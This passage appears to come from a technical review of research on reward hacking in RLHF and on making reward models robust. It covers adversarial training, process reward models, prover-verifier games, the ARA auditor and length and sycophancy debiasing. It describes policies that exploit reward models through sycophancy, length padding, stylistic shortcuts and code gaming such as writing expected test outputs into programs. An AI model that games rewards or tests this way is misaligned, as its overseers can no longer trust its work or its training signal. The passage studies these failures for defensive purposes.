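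Under best-of-16, PPO and DPO, the resulting policies were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful according to a language-model judge. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to weaker spurious correlations, but they base that on manually inspecting examples rather than on a controlled test.

REFORM and Adv-RM can train reward models to treat garbled text in opposite ways. Some of the responses REFORM labels as good are refusals full of spelling mistakes, which the reward model learns to score above harmful answers. Adv-RM tends to label garbled text as rejected. Both labels can be right, since a garbled refusal is better than fluent instructions for a crime and worse than a clear refusal. But a reward model that penalizes garbled text less also does less to train a policy to avoid it. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the KL penalty, or the base model in best-of-n sampling,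 will keep such text from appearing. Their defence therefore depends on keeping the policy close to its starting point, a constraint that robust reward models were supposed to make less necessary.

### Steps that a program can check

Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, can also be exploited. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition problems. The policies earned process rewards above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

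*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (APRM) trains a generator to rewrite a correct step so that it is wrong, and a reward model to detect the error. The generator gets 1 if the reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the reward model detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for judging the step correctly and −1 for misjudging it. A program decides whether the step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution, using checks such as algebraic equivalence, numerical values and units. This avoids Adv-RM's reliance on a second learned model but requires worked solutions, which do not exist for most open-ended requests.

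Both models have 8 billion parameters and train in turns, five updates at a time. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect old errors. The generator's mistakes became subtler over training. On one probability problem, it first miscounted the odd numbers on a die, and later took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one.

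The paper claims that the game converges quickly to an equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It argues that this follows because KL and entropy penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in that player's own policy. If the players' payoffs are not exactly opposed, this is enough only when the penalties are also strong compared with the players' influence on each other. The result also concerns policies rather than network weights, and the paper states in a footnote that it does not claim to find the equilibrium. The stabilising measures still helped in practice, since removing the entropy bonus and a game-specific optimiser reduced average accuracy from 85.2% to 78.4%.

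When used to guide four language models through mathematics problems, APRM reportedly beat the best earlier process reward model by an average of 3.4 points. A simple average of the paper's individual benchmark scores gives a gain of only 2.3 points. For Gemma-3-27B, the listed averages differ by 12.6 points, but the largest gain on any single benchmark is 6.4, so at least one of those averages must be wrong.

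The reinforcement learning results are more relevant to reward hacking. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with APRM's rewards reached 86.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 83.0% for the earlier process reward model and 80.0% for rewards based only on the final answer. This shows that the scores are useful for training, but the paper doesn't report how well they hold up under the kind of pressure that Tiwari and colleagues applied. They may hold up poorly, because the checking program requires the generator's steps to stay close to the originals. The reward model is therefore trained on subtle mistakes and on little of the strange text that a policy may eventually write.

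Prover-verifier games add a cooperative player. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct, while a "sneaky" prover writes wrong solutions to fool it and a "helpful" prover writes correct ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier became more robust over training, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's work. Like APRM, the method needs known answers. It also makes solutions less accurate than training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this loss of accuracy by having a separate model rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check.

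### Combining several kinds of adversarial training

The label is easiest to obtain when researchers damage a response themselves. A random typing error or an irrelevant sentence should not raise a response's score, whatever the response was like before. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, build on this idea for reward models and for search models that rank documents. For a response $y$ and a damaged version $\tilde y$, they add the penalty

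$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

to the usual loss, with $w$ setting its strength. The penalty is zero unless the damage raised the score. Their combined method draws the damage at random from three types: simple character and word errors, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. It also trains the model to rank pairs correctly when small, deliberately harmful shifts alter the vectors that represent the words.

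They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model by editing a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 steps. Inserting a sentence into a preferred response counted as a success if it raised the score at all.

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word errors | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
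| Plausible word swaps from a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Attacks with plausible word swaps still nearly always worked, though they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Training against one kind of damage often gave little protection against another, which is the main argument for combining different types of training. Among three existing reward models from the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

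Tamber and colleagues also show that a measured success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Against a search model trained against simple errors, 9% of attacks succeeded when the attacker ran a small search and 78% when it ran a larger one. Adv-RM's attacks failed after two rounds, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

They used the combined reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model and compared its answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. With medium-strength adversarial training, a language-model judge preferred the new policy in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With twice the KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The new policies also stayed closer to the reference model, which is consistent with less reward hacking but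 isn't direct evidence of it, because the study has no gold reward to show whether the ordinary policy's quality ever declined.

The combined training took about 36 GPU-hours for the 3-billion-parameter reward model and did not involve training an adversarial policy. That model's average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

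## Length, style and sycophancy: shortcuts within the preference data

An adversarial policy can expose errors outside the preference data, but it often misses shortcuts that the reward model learned from the annotators' choices. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs in a dataset. Perhaps the annotators wanted the extra detail, or perhaps they were in a hurry and took length as a sign of effort. A developer would want to reward length only in the first case. But the dataset is the same either way, so a method that uses only the comparisons, even one with the exact adversarial term, will produce the same reward model in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

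The missing information has to come from outside the comparisons. Someone can check responses against known facts, name a feature that should not count, or supply pairs of responses that differ only in that feature.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on ground truth. Its method, ARA, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate classifier, the Auditor, to detect responses that exploit it. The Auditor takes the vector that the reward model computes just before its score and outputs a probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good.

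A policy called the Hacker trains against both models. Apart from a KL penalty, its reward is

$$r(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response loses 0.05 points if the Auditor gives it a 90% probability of being genuine, and 2.3 points if the Auditor gives it a 1% probability. This rewards the Hacker for responses that score highly and also pass as genuine. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's recent responses and on up to 1,000 stored exploits that it previously failed to detect.

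The Auditor's examples of good responses are the dataset's preferred responses, which Beigi and colleagues check against a ground-truth measure for each task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so ARA filters them using two quantities. The excess reward $G$ is how much the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The alignment $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's activation space. It is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. ARA treats a response as an exploit if $(1-C)\,G$ is large.

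Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G = 2$. The product $G(1 - C)$ is then 0.2 if $C$ is 0.9, and 1.8 if $C$ is 0.1. This filter looks poorly suited to detecting length exploitation. When the preferred response is the longer one, the direction towards it partly represents length, so padding could produce a high $C$ and go undetected. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction, or caused by defects in the preference data, may need other remedies.

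In practice $C$ mattered little. Filtering by $G$ alone produced a final policy whose summaries averaged 169 tokens instead of 157, and whose sycophancy rate was 38.1% instead of 36.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating a response as suspect if it far outscores the preferred one. This resembles pessimism and shares its drawback of penalising unusually good answers.

Once the Auditor is trained, an ordinary policy trains on the reward $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's output, and $\gamma$ is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. On high-scoring test responses, the Auditor's output averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response at that average keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit at its average keeps 4%. The scores have to be positive, since multiplying a negative score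 by a small number would raise it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so they need rescaling first.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means passing the visible tests by a trick, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
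|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

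ARA's policy was almost as helpful as plain PPO's and hardly more sycophantic than the starting model. Its summaries were less than half as long as plain PPO's but overlapped slightly more with reference summaries, so they did not obviously lose content by being shorter. ARA also had the lowest rates of exploitation on the two other language models in the study. Beigi and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so an independent comparison might show smaller gaps.

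They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its use of two reward models that share biases. Adv-RM still reduced sycophancy by 20 points compared with plain PPO. Some of its effect on length may come from correcting off-data errors, since plain PPO's summaries were probably longer than most that the annotators saw.

The row for the retrained reward model separates the effect of the Hacker's responses from that of the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the Auditor's continuous control of the reward, whereas retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can get around. This explanation is unconvincing because the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the product $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$ is as fixed a function of the response as a retrained reward model's score. A likelier reason is that the Auditor's examples were checked against ground truth, or that a classifier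 uses the Hacker's responses better than preference training does. The ablation on training examples changes only the exploits, so it does not measure how much the ground-truth checks contributed.

The detection test is similarly ambiguous, because the Auditor could partly succeed by recognising where a text came from. The 500 genuine responses came from its set of checked dataset responses, while the exploits were high-scoring failures. The final policy was still helpful, which suggests that the Auditor learned more than this, since a model that only recognised dataset text would also have suppressed good new answers.

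Training on one shortcut also reduced others. ARA trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% reached by training on sycophancy itself. ARA trained on sycophancy reduced length from 347 tokens to 178. Training on code gaming helped less, leaving sycophancy at 54.8% and length at 246 tokens. Developers may therefore not need to name every shortcut in advance, but they still have to choose tasks that have a ground-truth check. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

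### Removing a named feature

A developer who can name the unwanted feature doesn't need an adversarial policy. ODIN (2024) targets length by giving the reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length, and using only the quality head during reinforcement learning. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the resulting policy's responses averaged 192 tokens, compared with 341 for plain PPO, and its sycophancy rate of 48.4% was close to Adv-RM's.

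Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim at counterfactual invariance for any feature that someone can label. Because pairs that differ only in the feature are hard to produce, they settle for a weaker condition, that rewards be statistically independent of the feature. They sort responses into bins by length, for example, and add a penalty to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

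Here $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. The penalty grows with that difference.

Requiring rewards to be independent of length can remove a real connection between length and quality. Suppose experts write longer answers because they know more. Padding an answer would not improve it, so a counterfactually invariant reward could still give the experts' answers higher scores on average. The independence penalty forbids this because it requires long and short answers to have the same distribution of rewards. Wang, Zhao and colleagues derive independence from a causal diagram in which nothing else connects length with quality, an assumption that fails in this example. A conditional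 version of the penalty compares the length bins separately within preferred and rejected responses. It lets long answers score higher on average if annotators choose them more often, which preserves more of the real connection but can also preserve more of the bias.

They tested both versions on an artificial kind of sycophancy. In 80% of the training pairs, the preferred response began with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the rejected one did. After PPO, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The figure was 92.67% for the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. This measure exaggerates a real improvement, because a policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, would use it in all 50 for only about 22% of prompts.

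Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data in which every positive review mentioned a particular subject. On film reviews that mentioned the subject, accuracy averaged 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and 57.6% with the conditional one. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy above 97%. The conditional penalty worked best against the opening phrase but worst on film reviews, so a developer would have to test both penalties.

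Training a reward model to defeat a small classifier, called an adversarial head, can remove more complicated traces of a named feature. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call their version DIR in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. For length, the head takes the difference between the hidden states of the two responses and predicts which response is longer, which is easier than predicting an exact token count.

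DIR penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the hidden states and the feature, meaning how much the hidden states reduce uncertainty about it. For a batch of $B$ pairs with hidden states $H_i$ and feature labels $b_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the head's predicted probability. The estimate is large if the head predicts a pair's own label much better than labels taken from the whole batch, and zero if its predictions do not depend on the hidden states. The head and the reward model take turns, with the head updated to predict better and the reward model to lower the estimate. The paper's printed loss has the opposite sign, which would make the feature easier to predict, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

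Li, Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs. On the benchmark RM-Bench, DIR slightly reduced the correlation between reward and response length, from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468, though the ideal value is unclear. Preferred responses in the training set were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707), so the correlation cannot simply reflect a tendency for longer responses to win. If the calculation pools responses to different prompts, it also includes differences in score between prompts, which are meaningless under the Bradley-Terry loss.

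The trained policies provide better evidence. After PPO with DIR's rewards, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and a language-model judge preferred them in 54.3% of comparisons. The policy averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained on an existing reward model. A simple length penalty of 0.001 points per token during PPO reduced average accuracy to 61.4%.

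*GUARD: Guiding Unbiased Alignment through Reward Debiasing* (2025) applies the same idea to social categories. It uses adversarial training to minimise the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories, and adds a curiosity bonus to PPO to keep the policy's responses varied. It reports nearly neutral results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests for social stereotypes, and smaller differences between categories after PPO. The method also handled the 19 harm categories of a safety dataset.

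Independence is a reasonable target when the category is a person's nationality, which should not affect the score of an otherwise identical answer. It is more doubtful when the category is a type of harm. If responses about one type of harm are more dangerous on average than responses about another, they should score lower on average, but independence rules this out.

### An adversarial head without a named feature

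*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which tries to avoid having to name the spurious feature. It converts the reward model's hidden state into two shorter vectors: a 128-dimensional "causal" vector $z^c$, which alone determines the reward, and a 512-dimensional "non-causal" vector $z^{nc}$, which is meant to hold irrelevant properties such as length. A reconstruction loss requires the two vectors together to preserve the original hidden state, and a KL penalty on each limits how much information it can carry.

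The adversarial head tries to predict the annotators' preferences from $z^{nc}$. Leaving out the reconstruction and KL terms, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder},\,\text{reward head}}\;\max_{\text{adversarial head}}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(z^c) - \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(z^{nc})\Big\}$$

where both losses are Bradley-Terry losses. A gradient reversal layer makes it possible to train both players in a single pass. The layer passes $z^{nc}$ to the head unchanged. When the gradient comes back, the layer multiplies it by a negative number. The head's weights therefore change to improve its predictions, while the encoder's weights change to make them worse.

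This objective does not identify spurious features, and it may even make the reward depend more on shortcuts within the preference data. If longer answers tend to win, length helps predict preferences. Training therefore removes length information from $z^{nc}$, where it would help the adversarial head. The reconstruction loss still requires that information, so it has to be encoded in $z^c$, which determines the reward. Only the KL penalty on $z^c$ counteracts this. Like InfoRM's bottleneck, that penalty discards features that predict the labels poorly, whether or not they matter to quality.

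The paper proves that its method can recover the relevant factors, up to a reversible transformation. The proof assumes data from several environments, which a single preference dataset does not provide. The spurious features must vary across these environments while the relation between real quality and reward stays the same. For example, if long answers won in one group of comparisons and lost in another, a method could infer that length was unreliable. The training procedure does not use data divided in this way.

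The experiments turned out better than this argument predicts. One experiment added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, exactly one response has the phrase in 68% of pairs, and it is the preferred one in 94% of those. Training on the preference loss alone would then add about 2.8 points to the reward of a response with the phrase. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of responses regardless of quality. The table gives accuracy on these altered test sets.

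| Reward model | Same source as training data | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM without the adversarial head | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The ordinary model's 59.2% on the first test suggests that it relied heavily on the phrase, since a reward model with CausalRM's accuracy that followed the phrase whenever only one response contained it would score about 62%. InfoRM's bottleneck recovered most of the loss, and the adversarial head accounts for the last 3.3 points. Without either KL penalty, accuracy fell to 46.0%, below chance, so the head does not work on its own. The paper's theory does not explain why a bottleneck should discard such a predictive phrase. The test also uses one fixed opening, which is much easier to separate from the rest of a response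 than real sycophancy, where the content changes to agree with the user.

On mathematics problems, average reward varied much less with response length under CausalRM (standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups) than under ODIN (0.12) or the MMD penalty (0.09). The ordinary reward model and the other general baselines had learned to give higher rewards to shorter solutions on these problems, so a penalty designed to correct a bias towards long answers would have made their bias worse.

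A reward model could also become insensitive to length by becoming insensitive to everything. To check for this, the study changed only the final answer of a solution from right to wrong. The reward fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with the ordinary reward model and 29.1% with InfoRM. Policies trained on these rewards solved 74.0%, 67.8% and 48.0% of problems similar to the training data, respectively. InfoRM's policy did so badly partly because it often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. InfoRM had done well in its inventors' experiments and in Beigi and colleagues' comparison, so a method's ranking can depend heavily on the task and on who runs the experiment.

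For dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with CausalRM to the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 54.8% of comparisons, and preferred the latter in 12.1%. Two other judges gave similar results. CausalRM adds little training time, since the mathematics reward model took 6.5 hours to train instead of 6.2.

### Pairs that isolate a feature

Pairs of responses that differ in only one respect give the most direct evidence about a shortcut, and a small number of them can change a reward model substantially. Li, Cheng and colleagues added two sets of false preferences to 71,600 ordinary pairs. In about 500 of the added pairs, the preferred response was a copy of the other in bold type, and in about 1,000 it was a copy formatted as a list. Because the responses were otherwise identical, a reward model could fit these pairs only by rewarding the formatting. An ordinary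 reward model trained on this mixture preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

DIR reduced the two figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% would mean no preference. Deleting the false pairs worked equally well, but accuracy then fell by 4 to 8 points in all four categories of the RewardBench benchmark. The deleted pairs were about 2% of the data and all were mislabelled, so a drop this large is surprising, and differences of this size may partly be noise. With DIR, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in one category and rose by 6 to 9 points in the other three.

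If a few hundred pairs with identical content can teach a reward model to favour bold text, a similar number labelled as ties might teach it not to. Such pairs are easy to make for formatting, which a program can add or remove, but harder to make for length or sycophancy.

RRM (2024) avoids the need for careful rewrites by using responses to other prompts. If both responses in a pair answer some other question, neither is useful, so the pair can count as a tie regardless of length or formatting. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the original pairs and training adds an equal number of such ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the longer answer now wins 60% of the time, so the best weight on length falls from 0.85 to 0.41. The weight on answering the question correctly does not shrink this way, because neither response in an added pair answers it correctly.

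RRM can therefore distinguish some shortcuts from real merits, which the adversarial term cannot do. To do so, it relies on the assumption that whatever makes a response good depends on the prompt. Clear writing does not depend much on the prompt, so RRM would reduce the weight of clarity as well as length. It would also miss sycophantic agreement, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said.

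Some benchmarks test reward models with controlled pairs of responses. RM-Bench, for example, has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions. Its hard comparisons pair a correct response in a plainer style with an incorrect one in a more elaborate style. Suppose a reward model gives one point for correctness and 0.6 for each step up in style. It ranks every pair correctly when the styles match, but it gives a concise correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer with Markdown 1.2, so it fails that comparison. The difference between accuracy on matched and hard pairs measures how far style can outweigh correctness.

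*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses that differ in style to repair a reward model without retraining it. The method applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It compares the paired responses to find the features that respond strongly and consistently to style, then suppresses those features when the reward model computes a score. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points, while overall performance was preserved. An earlier approach that suppressed activations directly lowered performance, because single activations mix style with other information.

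reWordBench tests wording instead of style. It alters the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark in ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing. A reward model that changes its ranking is relying on something in the original wording. This can reveal off-data errors as well as shortcuts, since an altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. RewardBench 2 has a different purpose. It mostly asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, which makes guessing less successful, but it does not systematically hold content fixed while style changes.

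Better accuracy on such benchmarks does not guarantee a better policy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used various reward models to label preference data, then trained language models on the labels with DPO. Average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks did not correlate with the quality of the trained models. The reward model with the best accuracy on both benchmarks often produced worse policies than less accurate reward models to which a debiasing method had been applied. Two existing debiasing methods tended to lower the policies' win rates and MT-Bench scores, while the paper's own method maintained or improved them.
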